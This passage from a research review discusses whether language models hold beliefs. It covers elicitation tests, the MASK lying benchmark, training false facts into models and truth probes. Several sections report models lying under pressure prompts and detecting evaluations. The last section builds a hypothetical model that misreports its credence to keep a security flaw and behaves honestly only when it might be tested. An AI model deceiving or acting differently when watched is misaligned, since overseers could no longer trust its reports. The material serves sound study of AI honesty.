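Leaving the utilities open has a disadvantage, as Ana and Clara illustrated. Suppose a model always reports half the probability it acts on. Halving the probabilities preserves their order and loses no information, so the model passes both tests, and we can find utilities that make 0.35 fit its choices as well as 0.7. The tests can therefore show that a model doesn't act on the belief it reports, but passing them doesn't establish that it does. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it.

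### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning. Two tasks used the records of real patients, which contained signs of structural heart disease or diabetes. The other two used artificial cases of fever and crying in children, drawn from probability networks that a specialist had built. For each task, the researchers used 200 cases and asked the questions five times. The model gave a probability in one conversation, and in another it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

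The sufficiency test failed in all 16 pairings of a model with a task. To see how much the reports left out, the researchers trained a program to predict who was ill from the reported probability, and then from the probability and the model's decision together. The first column of figures shows how much the decision reduced the prediction error on average:

| Model | Reduction in error from adding the decision | Tasks with choices in strict order |
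|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

On average, then, the stronger models' reports contained most of the information about the patient that their decisions did. In five of the 16 pairings, the decision improved the prediction by less than 1 per cent or made it slightly worse. But on heart disease, a difficult task, knowing DeepSeek's decision reduced the error by 22 per cent, more than the 15 per cent for Llama.

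Choices were in strict order in 9 of the 16 pairings. In six others, the results were consistent with choices that stayed level in places, and in one, Llama on fever, the choices moved backwards. No model's choices were in strict order for diabetes. Llama's choices on crying followed its reports in the clearest order of any pairing, but they also carried the most information that the reports lacked.

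A model can fail the sufficiency test and still have a belief. If it reports both 0.27 and 0.33 as 0.3, its decisions will still reflect the difference. Asking for the report and the decision in separate conversations can have the same effect, because a model that reasons afresh each time may reach 0.3 when it reports and 0.4 when it decides. Each figure is a slightly different estimate from the same evidence, so the decision adds information even if the model acts perfectly on its view at the time. This could account for much of the small leftover in the strong models, though it seems less likely to explain Llama's average of 15 per cent.

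The researchers also checked whether the reports obeyed the law of total probability. Models that did well on the decision tests were not reliably better at this.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treated a model's belief as a latent variable, an unobserved number that they inferred from many answers, each of which may reflect it imperfectly. They collected 500 cases in each of three domains (kidney disease, the game Werewolf and social science experiments) and asked nine models 16 questions about every case. Three questions asked for a likelihood, one as a number, one as a choice among five ranges, and one as a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these simply asked what to do, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, while the other 12 also stated a threshold, a pair of costs or a bet, with cut-offs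 from 5 to 33.3 per cent.

If z is the latent belief, their formula for each decision amounts to

odds of acting = (odds given by z / odds at the threshold)^b

where the threshold and b are estimated from the model's answers about other cases. The larger b is, the more sharply the model switches at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4, and b is 2. If z is 0.5, its odds are four times those at the threshold, so the odds of acting are 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If z is 0.1, the model acts about 16 per cent of the time.

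The formula is restrictive because it uses one z for all 16 answers about a patient, and every decision to act must become more likely as z rises. If a model improvised each answer separately, knowing some of the answers wouldn't help predict the rest.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from most of the cases and tested it on new ones. They inferred z from a model's three likelihood answers about a new patient and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the likelihood answers from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The weaker models were much less predictable.

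They then allowed each case two hidden numbers instead of one. This would have improved the predictions if, for example, a model's decisions depended on both how probable the disease was and how frail the patient seemed, but it did not. Replacing the formula with more flexible curves made no difference either. These results are the study's best evidence that one quantity underlies the answers.

The formula also worked in new settings. Smolin and Wilder estimated it from two of the three domains and predicted decisions in the third, or estimated it from two ways of stating the decision and predicted decisions stated the remaining way. For the best models, the formula ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Predictions for the weaker models lost much more accuracy, which suggests that an observer has to learn those models' behaviour afresh in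 every setting.

In the best models, a single stated probability captured over 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing that all the other answers achieved. For example, if guessing put 50 per cent of pairs in the right order, all the other answers 90 per cent, and the stated probability alone 87 per cent, the share would be 37/40, or about 92 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder repeated the sufficiency test with z in place of the single report. For the highly capable models, the information left over in the decisions was below 5 per cent by their measure. We would expect this if the failures Yamin and colleagues found came partly from noise in single reports. But the comparison favours the models, because z was inferred from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested.

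### When the scale is wrong

Because most of the decisions came with stated costs, this method can detect a model that reports half the probability it holds. If told to act at a probability of 20 per cent, such a model would act when it reported only 10 per cent. But the method requires assuming that the model adopts the costs in the prompt, the kind of assumption Yamin and colleagues wanted to avoid.

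GPT-5.6 Terra started betting at probabilities close to the thresholds in its instructions. The weaker models often required a higher probability, which can make them seem to contradict themselves. For example, a model might put an event at 60 per cent but turn down a bet that is worth taking at anything above 33 per cent. But if it reliably accepts such bets once its reported probability reaches 70 per cent, an observer can still predict both its report and its betting decision from one number. Smolin and Wilder conclude that the weaker models can have degrees of belief that they don't hold as probabilities.

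This distinction may explain some of the conflict with Pal and colleagues, who counted a bet as inconsistent whenever it was on the wrong side of the market. A model could fail that test often and still be predictable. Pal and colleagues also used different models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and several small open models), while Smolin and Wilder's strongest results come from models released in 2026. Neither study tested the newer models on the Metaculus bets, so we can't say how much of the improvement comes from the newer models and how much from simpler decisions with no market price to interpret.

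### Which entity holds the belief?

If the sixteen answers reflect a belief, it isn't obvious what holds that belief. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates in *Where is the Mind?*. One is the model itself, the fixed set of numbers that training produces. But thousands of conversations use the same model at once. If one user pastes in a forecast of heavy rain and another pastes in a forecast of sunshine, the model will plan for rain in one conversation and sun in the other, and no single belief about the weather fits both.

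Hardware is a worse candidate for the believer, because a company may process successive parts of one conversation in different data centres, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. Many philosophers therefore prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever machines it runs on. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers ties the believer to the thread of the conversation. If a company switches to another model halfway through, the same believer continues on Chalmers's view, whereas a new one takes over on the virtual-instance view.

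Smolin and Wilder tested part of this question with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Since a model's answer depends partly on the reasoning it has just written, they collected 20 separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases and asked all 16 questions after every passage. They then predicted the answers given after one passage, using either other answers given after the same passage or answers given after a different passage about the same case. Answers from a different passage were usually still useful for predicting, so runs of the same model tend to share opinions. Answers from the same passage generally gave better predictions, sometimes much better.

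So part of what we would call the belief comes with the model, and part develops during a run. It may do little harm to speak of what the model believes about kidney disease in general, but after a page of reasoning about a particular patient, we have to say which run we mean. The experiment measures how much accuracy we lose by attributing the belief to the wrong one, though it doesn't establish whether the belief really belongs to the model or to the run.

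The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything lasts long enough to hold a belief through a conversation. As Keeling and Street (2026) describe his view, the characters we talk to are projections in the user's mind, because the processing is spread over several separate systems. On Birch's account, only the transcript and the similarity of the models that read it connect one step of a conversation to the next.

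Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries forward much more than the words. When it processes a word, it stores internal values that later steps use. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 channels for passing these values forward, so the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions. This is a good answer to the claim that the connections are thin, but it is less clear that they go beyond the transcript. The same model reading the same words computes the same values again, which is why Smolin and Wilder could resume a line of reasoning by replaying its text. Beckmann and Butlin could say that what counts is how the information actually travels, whether or not we could recreate it.

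They also take seriously the idea that beliefs belong to a persona, the character a model adopts. Developers train models to behave as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make a model adopt a different persona. In some experiments, training a model to write insecure computer code made it behave like a malicious character on unrelated subjects too, so a persona can persist across conversations. This complicates any test of belief. If we tell a model that the earth is flat and it starts planning voyages to the edge, we may have changed its belief or only prompted it to role-play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes how hard it is to tell these apart, and argues that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals. Smolin and Wilder asked each model direct questions in its usual role, so their results don't show whether a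 belief would persist if the model adopted another persona.

### Prediction and belief

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models. They hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or any particular internal mechanism, only the right patterns in the system's behaviour as a whole. If Goldstein and Lederman are right, Smolin and Wilder's results are direct evidence that the best models have beliefs about kidney patients and Werewolf players.

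It is hard to say how well a probability must predict a system's answers before the system counts as having a belief. A simple program could add up points for a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, convert the total into a probability of kidney disease, and compare it with whatever threshold the user enters. That probability would predict all the program's answers perfectly. The program would also pass Yamin and colleagues' tests, and do better than GPT-5, but few people would say that it believes anything about the patient.

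An interpretationist can answer that the program's behaviour is so narrow that we don't need beliefs to predict it. The points table predicts it just as well and is no harder to use. We have no such table for a language model. The same method worked when the model had to judge from a long transcript whether a player was lying about his role, and a formula estimated from two subjects predicted decisions in a third. This reply is persuasive, but it makes the case for belief depend on the range of behaviour that beliefs predict, and so far that range is modest. Every question in the study was about a single yes-or-no fact and called for a single answer. Smolin and Wilder say the next step is to see whether beliefs predict behaviour in other kinds of task.

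A sceptic can accept all these predictions and still deny that the models believe anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. But the models' inconsistencies are a weak argument for that denial, because by the same standard most people would have very few beliefs. People also change their answers when someone rewords the question, and Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players failed to act on their own reports in almost half of their games.

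Her better argument is that behaviour is the wrong place to look for beliefs. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and has a certain function, so two systems could behave alike even if only one had beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether a model has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for the dispositions inconclusive.

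Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give a different reason for scepticism in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model that writes "0.7" hasn't said anything about rain, and there is no report to compare with a belief. But the number is still informative, even if it is meaningless in this sense. It could be a sign of the state that guides the model's decisions, as smoke is a sign of fire. The argument therefore counts against calling the number a report, but doesn't by itself show that the model has no belief for the number to indicate.

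Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which lets people who disagree about whether models have beliefs discuss the same behaviour. Whether we say "belief" or "quasi-belief" makes no difference to predicting if a model that reports 0.3 will recommend a test. It matters more for predicting what the model will do in cases researchers haven't tried. If a single internal state produces all sixteen answers, we have some reason to expect it to guide what the model does in a long task too. But the model may instead have learned sixteen ways of answering that happen to agree, in which case the agreement could stop as soon as the task changes.

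More questions of the same kind won't distinguish between these possibilities, but an experiment on the model's internal states might. Researchers could look for a state that rises and falls with z, alter it, and ask all 16 questions again. If the stated probability and the 13 decisions changed together, a representationalist would have much of the evidence she wanted. If only the stated probability changed, the model would have a state that controls its reports but not its choices.

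## Can an agent misreport a belief if belief is what elicitation returns?

If a model's choices didn't match the beliefs it reported, we might suspect it of lying. Whether it could be lying depends on what a belief is.

Suppose Ana is 90 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow. She wants her neighbour's noisy garden party to fail, so when he asks, she tells him the chance is 10 per cent. Most people would call this a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition, on which lying means making a statement you believe to be false and intending someone to accept it as true. A lie therefore requires a statement that differs from the speaker's belief. But if Ana's belief is the answer she gives when the neighbour asks, the two can never differ, and she is sincere whatever she intends.

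An operationalist could instead define her belief by her bets. She could then misreport her belief in words, but she can also bluff with bets. If she knows the neighbour is watching, she might charge only 20p each for a few tickets that pay £1 if it rains. By her own figures she expects to lose 70p on each ticket, but she may accept that for a quiet garden next month. The new definition implies that she expects a dry day. Choosing a different procedure only changes which kind of misreporting is impossible.

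An agent can misreport a belief if no single elicitation procedure settles what the agent believes. Ana's "10 per cent" is a misreport because there is better evidence of what she believes. She has brought in her washing, told her sister 90 per cent, and had a reason to mislead the neighbour but none to mislead her sister. A functionalist will say that this is evidence of a state she is hiding. An interpretationist will say that her behaviour as a whole makes it true that she expects rain, and that her motives explain the one exception, her answer to the neighbour.

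The drawback is that no single answer now settles what Ana believes. Anyone who accuses her of lying has to judge which evidence is better, usually by making assumptions about what she wants. If everything she said and did fitted a probability of 10 per cent, we would have no grounds for the accusation, even if it were true.

### Paying partisans to be accurate

When pollsters ask Americans whether unemployment rose or fell under a certain president, Democrats and Republicans often give different answers. They may believe different things, or some of them may give answers they don't believe because those answers favor their party. John Bullock and colleagues tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by paying some people for correct answers. Small payments reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for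 "don't know", the total reduction was about four fifths.

Suppose Ben believes to degree 0.8 that unemployment fell under a president he dislikes, but saying that it rose gives him satisfaction worth 10p. With no payment, he says it rose. If a correct answer pays £1, "fell" is worth 80p to him and "rose" is worth 20p + 10p = 30p, so he says it fell. Another partisan gets the same satisfaction from saying "rose" but has no idea which answer is correct. He can expect 50p from either answer, plus the 10p for "rose", so paying for correct answers doesn't change what he says. If "don't know" pays 70p, he will admit that he doesn't know, and Ben will still say "fell".

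If a belief is whatever the ordinary survey returns, Ben believed that unemployment rose and stopped believing it when he was offered £1. More plausibly, he held the same belief throughout. His unpaid answer favoured his own party because he wanted to cheer for it, and the payment gave him no reason to favour either side.

But payment might also make people think harder and form a new belief, or lead them to give the answer they expect the researchers to count as correct. Danz and colleagues found that students misreported more often when they saw exactly how the payments worked, so paying for an answer doesn't by itself make it better evidence. The gap that remains may reflect real disagreement, or some people may value cheering more than the money.

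### A test for lying

MASK applies the same idea to language models, but it removes a pressure to lie instead of adding a reason to be accurate. It contains 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 per cent).

Suppose a pressure prompt makes the model a press officer for a politician who has boasted that the rate was below 5 per cent, and a journalist asks for the figure. In separate conversations, the researchers neutrally ask the model three times whether the rate was above 5 per cent, then ask two related questions. If all the answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. If the model says "above" when asked neutrally and "below" to the journalist, it has lied. If it evades the journalist's question, or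 its neutral answers conflict, the researchers don't count a lie.

Separating belief from truth in this way makes it possible to distinguish honesty from accuracy. A model that wrongly believes the rate was 4 per cent is inaccurate but honest when it tells the journalist so. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and found that those trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. Among the best-known models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2.

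Some later models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives honesty rates of 95.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 put that model slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of most of the company's other models. But in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described that model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the falsehood would do little harm.

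The usual honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model can score well by having no beliefs. A model that contradicted itself on every neutral question would score 100 per cent. Scale Labs' public ranking of models, *MASK*, acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score, and reports that evasions and missing beliefs make up about 25 to 35 per cent of responses.

### What the neutral answer assumes

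Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as its consistent answer when it is under no direct pressure to lie. This still defines belief by a procedure, so the same puzzle applies to the neutral questions, because a model can't lie in answering them. Suppose a company trains a model to deny a fault in one of its products no matter who asks. The model denies the fault both when asked neutrally and when under pressure, so MASK records the answer as honest.

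As a check, the researchers released GPT-4o from its role after it had answered under pressure and asked whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with MASK's verdicts in 84 per cent of cases. This is useful support for the verdicts, because the question is different and comes in the same conversation as the suspected lie. But the reply is another answer from the same model, and a model that had lied could also deny having done so.

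MASK also assumes that the model keeps its neutral belief when the pressure starts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a case where this may be false. After Google's Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The paper suggests that the instruction may have changed Gemini's belief about which model it was. If so, "I am Qwen" contradicts what Gemini says in other conversations without being a lie.

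Other prompts seem only to get the model to play a role. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described how it snapped to attention and kept its face calm. MASK would count this as a lie, although novelists write such lines without deceiving anyone. When the same researchers asked several models whether prompts like these were likely in real use, most rated them much less plausible than a set of genuine prompts. The question itself may have lowered the ratings for these prompts, but Gemini narrated the scene without being asked whether it was realistic.

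Lying also requires an intention to mislead, which Ren and colleagues try to build into the scenarios but do not check separately. MASK most directly measures how often a model will contradict its usual answer when instructions or circumstances push it to. This is useful to know about a model that will write press releases, but it may tell us less about other kinds of deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game of hidden roles, and found no statistically significant relationship. Twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship, and winning such a game takes skill at deceiving as well as willingness.

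### Teaching a model something false

A neutral answer is better evidence of belief if the model also relies on it elsewhere. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with falsehoods they had put into models. One was that cakes normally bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual figure is 350. They generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the falsehood as common knowledge. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and as many ordinary web pages.

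They then gave the model tasks that didn't ask about the fact. It had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. With most of the 24 falsehoods they tried, the trained model usually worked from the false version. Stating the falsehood in the model's instructions had a similar effect on these tasks.

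The two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. They either told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, or had a second model argue with it over four turns. Models that had only read the falsehood in their instructions often gave it up. Those trained on the documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the other model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made hardly any difference.

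It would be odd to call such a model a liar when it recommends 450 degrees, because it also relies on that mistake when it writes code. When the falsehood is in the instructions, the model seems more to be role-playing until someone objects. Neutral questions alone could miss this difference.

Training worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the true law is an inverse square). It used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to find what was wrong with a text. Slocum and colleagues treat beliefs as more or less deep, which suits this case. Neither the physics answers nor the criticism is obviously the model's real opinion.

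### Looking for the belief inside

If we could read a belief from a model's internal activity, we wouldn't have to choose between its answers. Researchers usually try to do this with probes, and they train most of these on sentences that people have labelled as true or false. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that the labels bring in outside information, so the result is hard to interpret as the model's own belief. A probe might learn to pick out what its trainers think is true, using information that the model itself never uses.

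Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They gave the model each statement with its opposite and looked for a pattern in its activity that behaved like a probability. If the pattern gives the statement a and its opposite b, their method makes this quantity as small as possible:

(a + b − 1)² + min(a, b)²

The first term requires the two numbers to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving everything 0.5. With 0.9 and 0.1 the total is 0.01, with 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25, and with 0.9 and 0.9 it is 1.45.

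Levinstein and Herrmann objected in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that truth isn't the only property that tends to switch from yes to no when we negate a sentence. "Most people believe this" does too. A probe that detected popular opinion could score just as well, but it would mislead us where a model disagreed with most people.

Later probes generalise better than the one that failed on statements containing "not", but what they detect is still unclear. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to their false facts. Except for the most absurd falsehoods, it mostly classified them as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did so even when the falsehood appeared only in the instructions, although the model often abandoned those claims when challenged. So the probe may detect what the model is treating as true in the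 current conversation. If so, it could classify a claim as believed when the model is only acting as if it were true.

The researchers then used a smaller model to train a second kind of probe to separate planted falsehoods from true statements. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The model may still have believed the ones it caught, since the probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was, perhaps because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

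Altering a model's internal activity provides a different kind of evidence. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that pushing Llama 3.3 70B's activity in a direction associated with honesty raised its MASK score from 54 per cent to as much as 81. The push clearly affects whether the model contradicts itself, but it may do so by making the model more likely to say what it believes, or just less likely to play the part in the prompt.

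Anthropic has also used a tool that translates Claude Opus 5's internal activity into short descriptions. In some conversations where the model invented facts, the descriptions indicated that it was representing them as fabrications. This comes closer to catching a misreport than a true-or-false probe does, because it concerns how the model represented its own statement while making it. But monitoring had already flagged these conversations, and most came from an early version of the model, so they don't show how often this happens. The descriptions are also generated text and could be wrong.

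### A deceiver who never slips

Internal evidence matters most when behaviour can't distinguish a false report from an honest one. Suppose a model believes to degree 0.8 that a program has a security flaw, and has the goal of keeping the flaw there. Whenever it might be under test, it reports 0.4 and makes every decision as an honest model with a belief of 0.4 would. It recommends a repair if the stated costs justify one at a probability of 0.3 or higher, and advises against a repair if they justify one only at 0.5 or higher. Smolin and Wilder's method would infer a belief of about 0.4 for both models. No test that uses only the answers can tell the models apart, because their answers are the same.

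If the model halves all its other probabilities too, it can also pass the two tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which acknowledges that a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport and pass.

Asking the same question in different words is a good way to expose confusion, but a model that is keeping up a lie will give the same false answer each time. Raising the stakes works better with people. By her own figures, Ana lost 70p on every ticket she sold to support her story, and she would probably have stopped if the tickets had been for £1,000. But a model that acts on 0.4 in a test usually loses only the points described in the prompt.

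An interpretationist can object that a model that acted in every possible situation as though the probability were 0.4 would simply have a credence of 0.4. That seems right, but a model can deceive without going that far if it acts on 0.8 when it expects nobody to check, for instance by relying on the flaw later. The two models would then act differently when they expect no check, and a test could in principle reveal the difference by creating such a situation.

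It is hard to make the occasion convincing. Claude Opus 5 was right 95 per cent of the time when the UK AI Security Institute showed it pairs of real and imitation tasks and asked which was which. Nobody knows to what extent models act on a suspicion that a task is an imitation without mentioning it. Anthropic accepts that a clever enough model could fool its assessment by hiding what the model intends or can do.

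A probe might detect the 0.8 even if the model never acted on it, but researchers would first have to show that the probe works on models that deceive in this way. That requires examples known to be deceptive, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that we don't yet have enough of them. Researchers can train a model to deceive and check whether a probe detects the deception. But a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. A probe that detects the reflex could still miss a model that plans to deceive.
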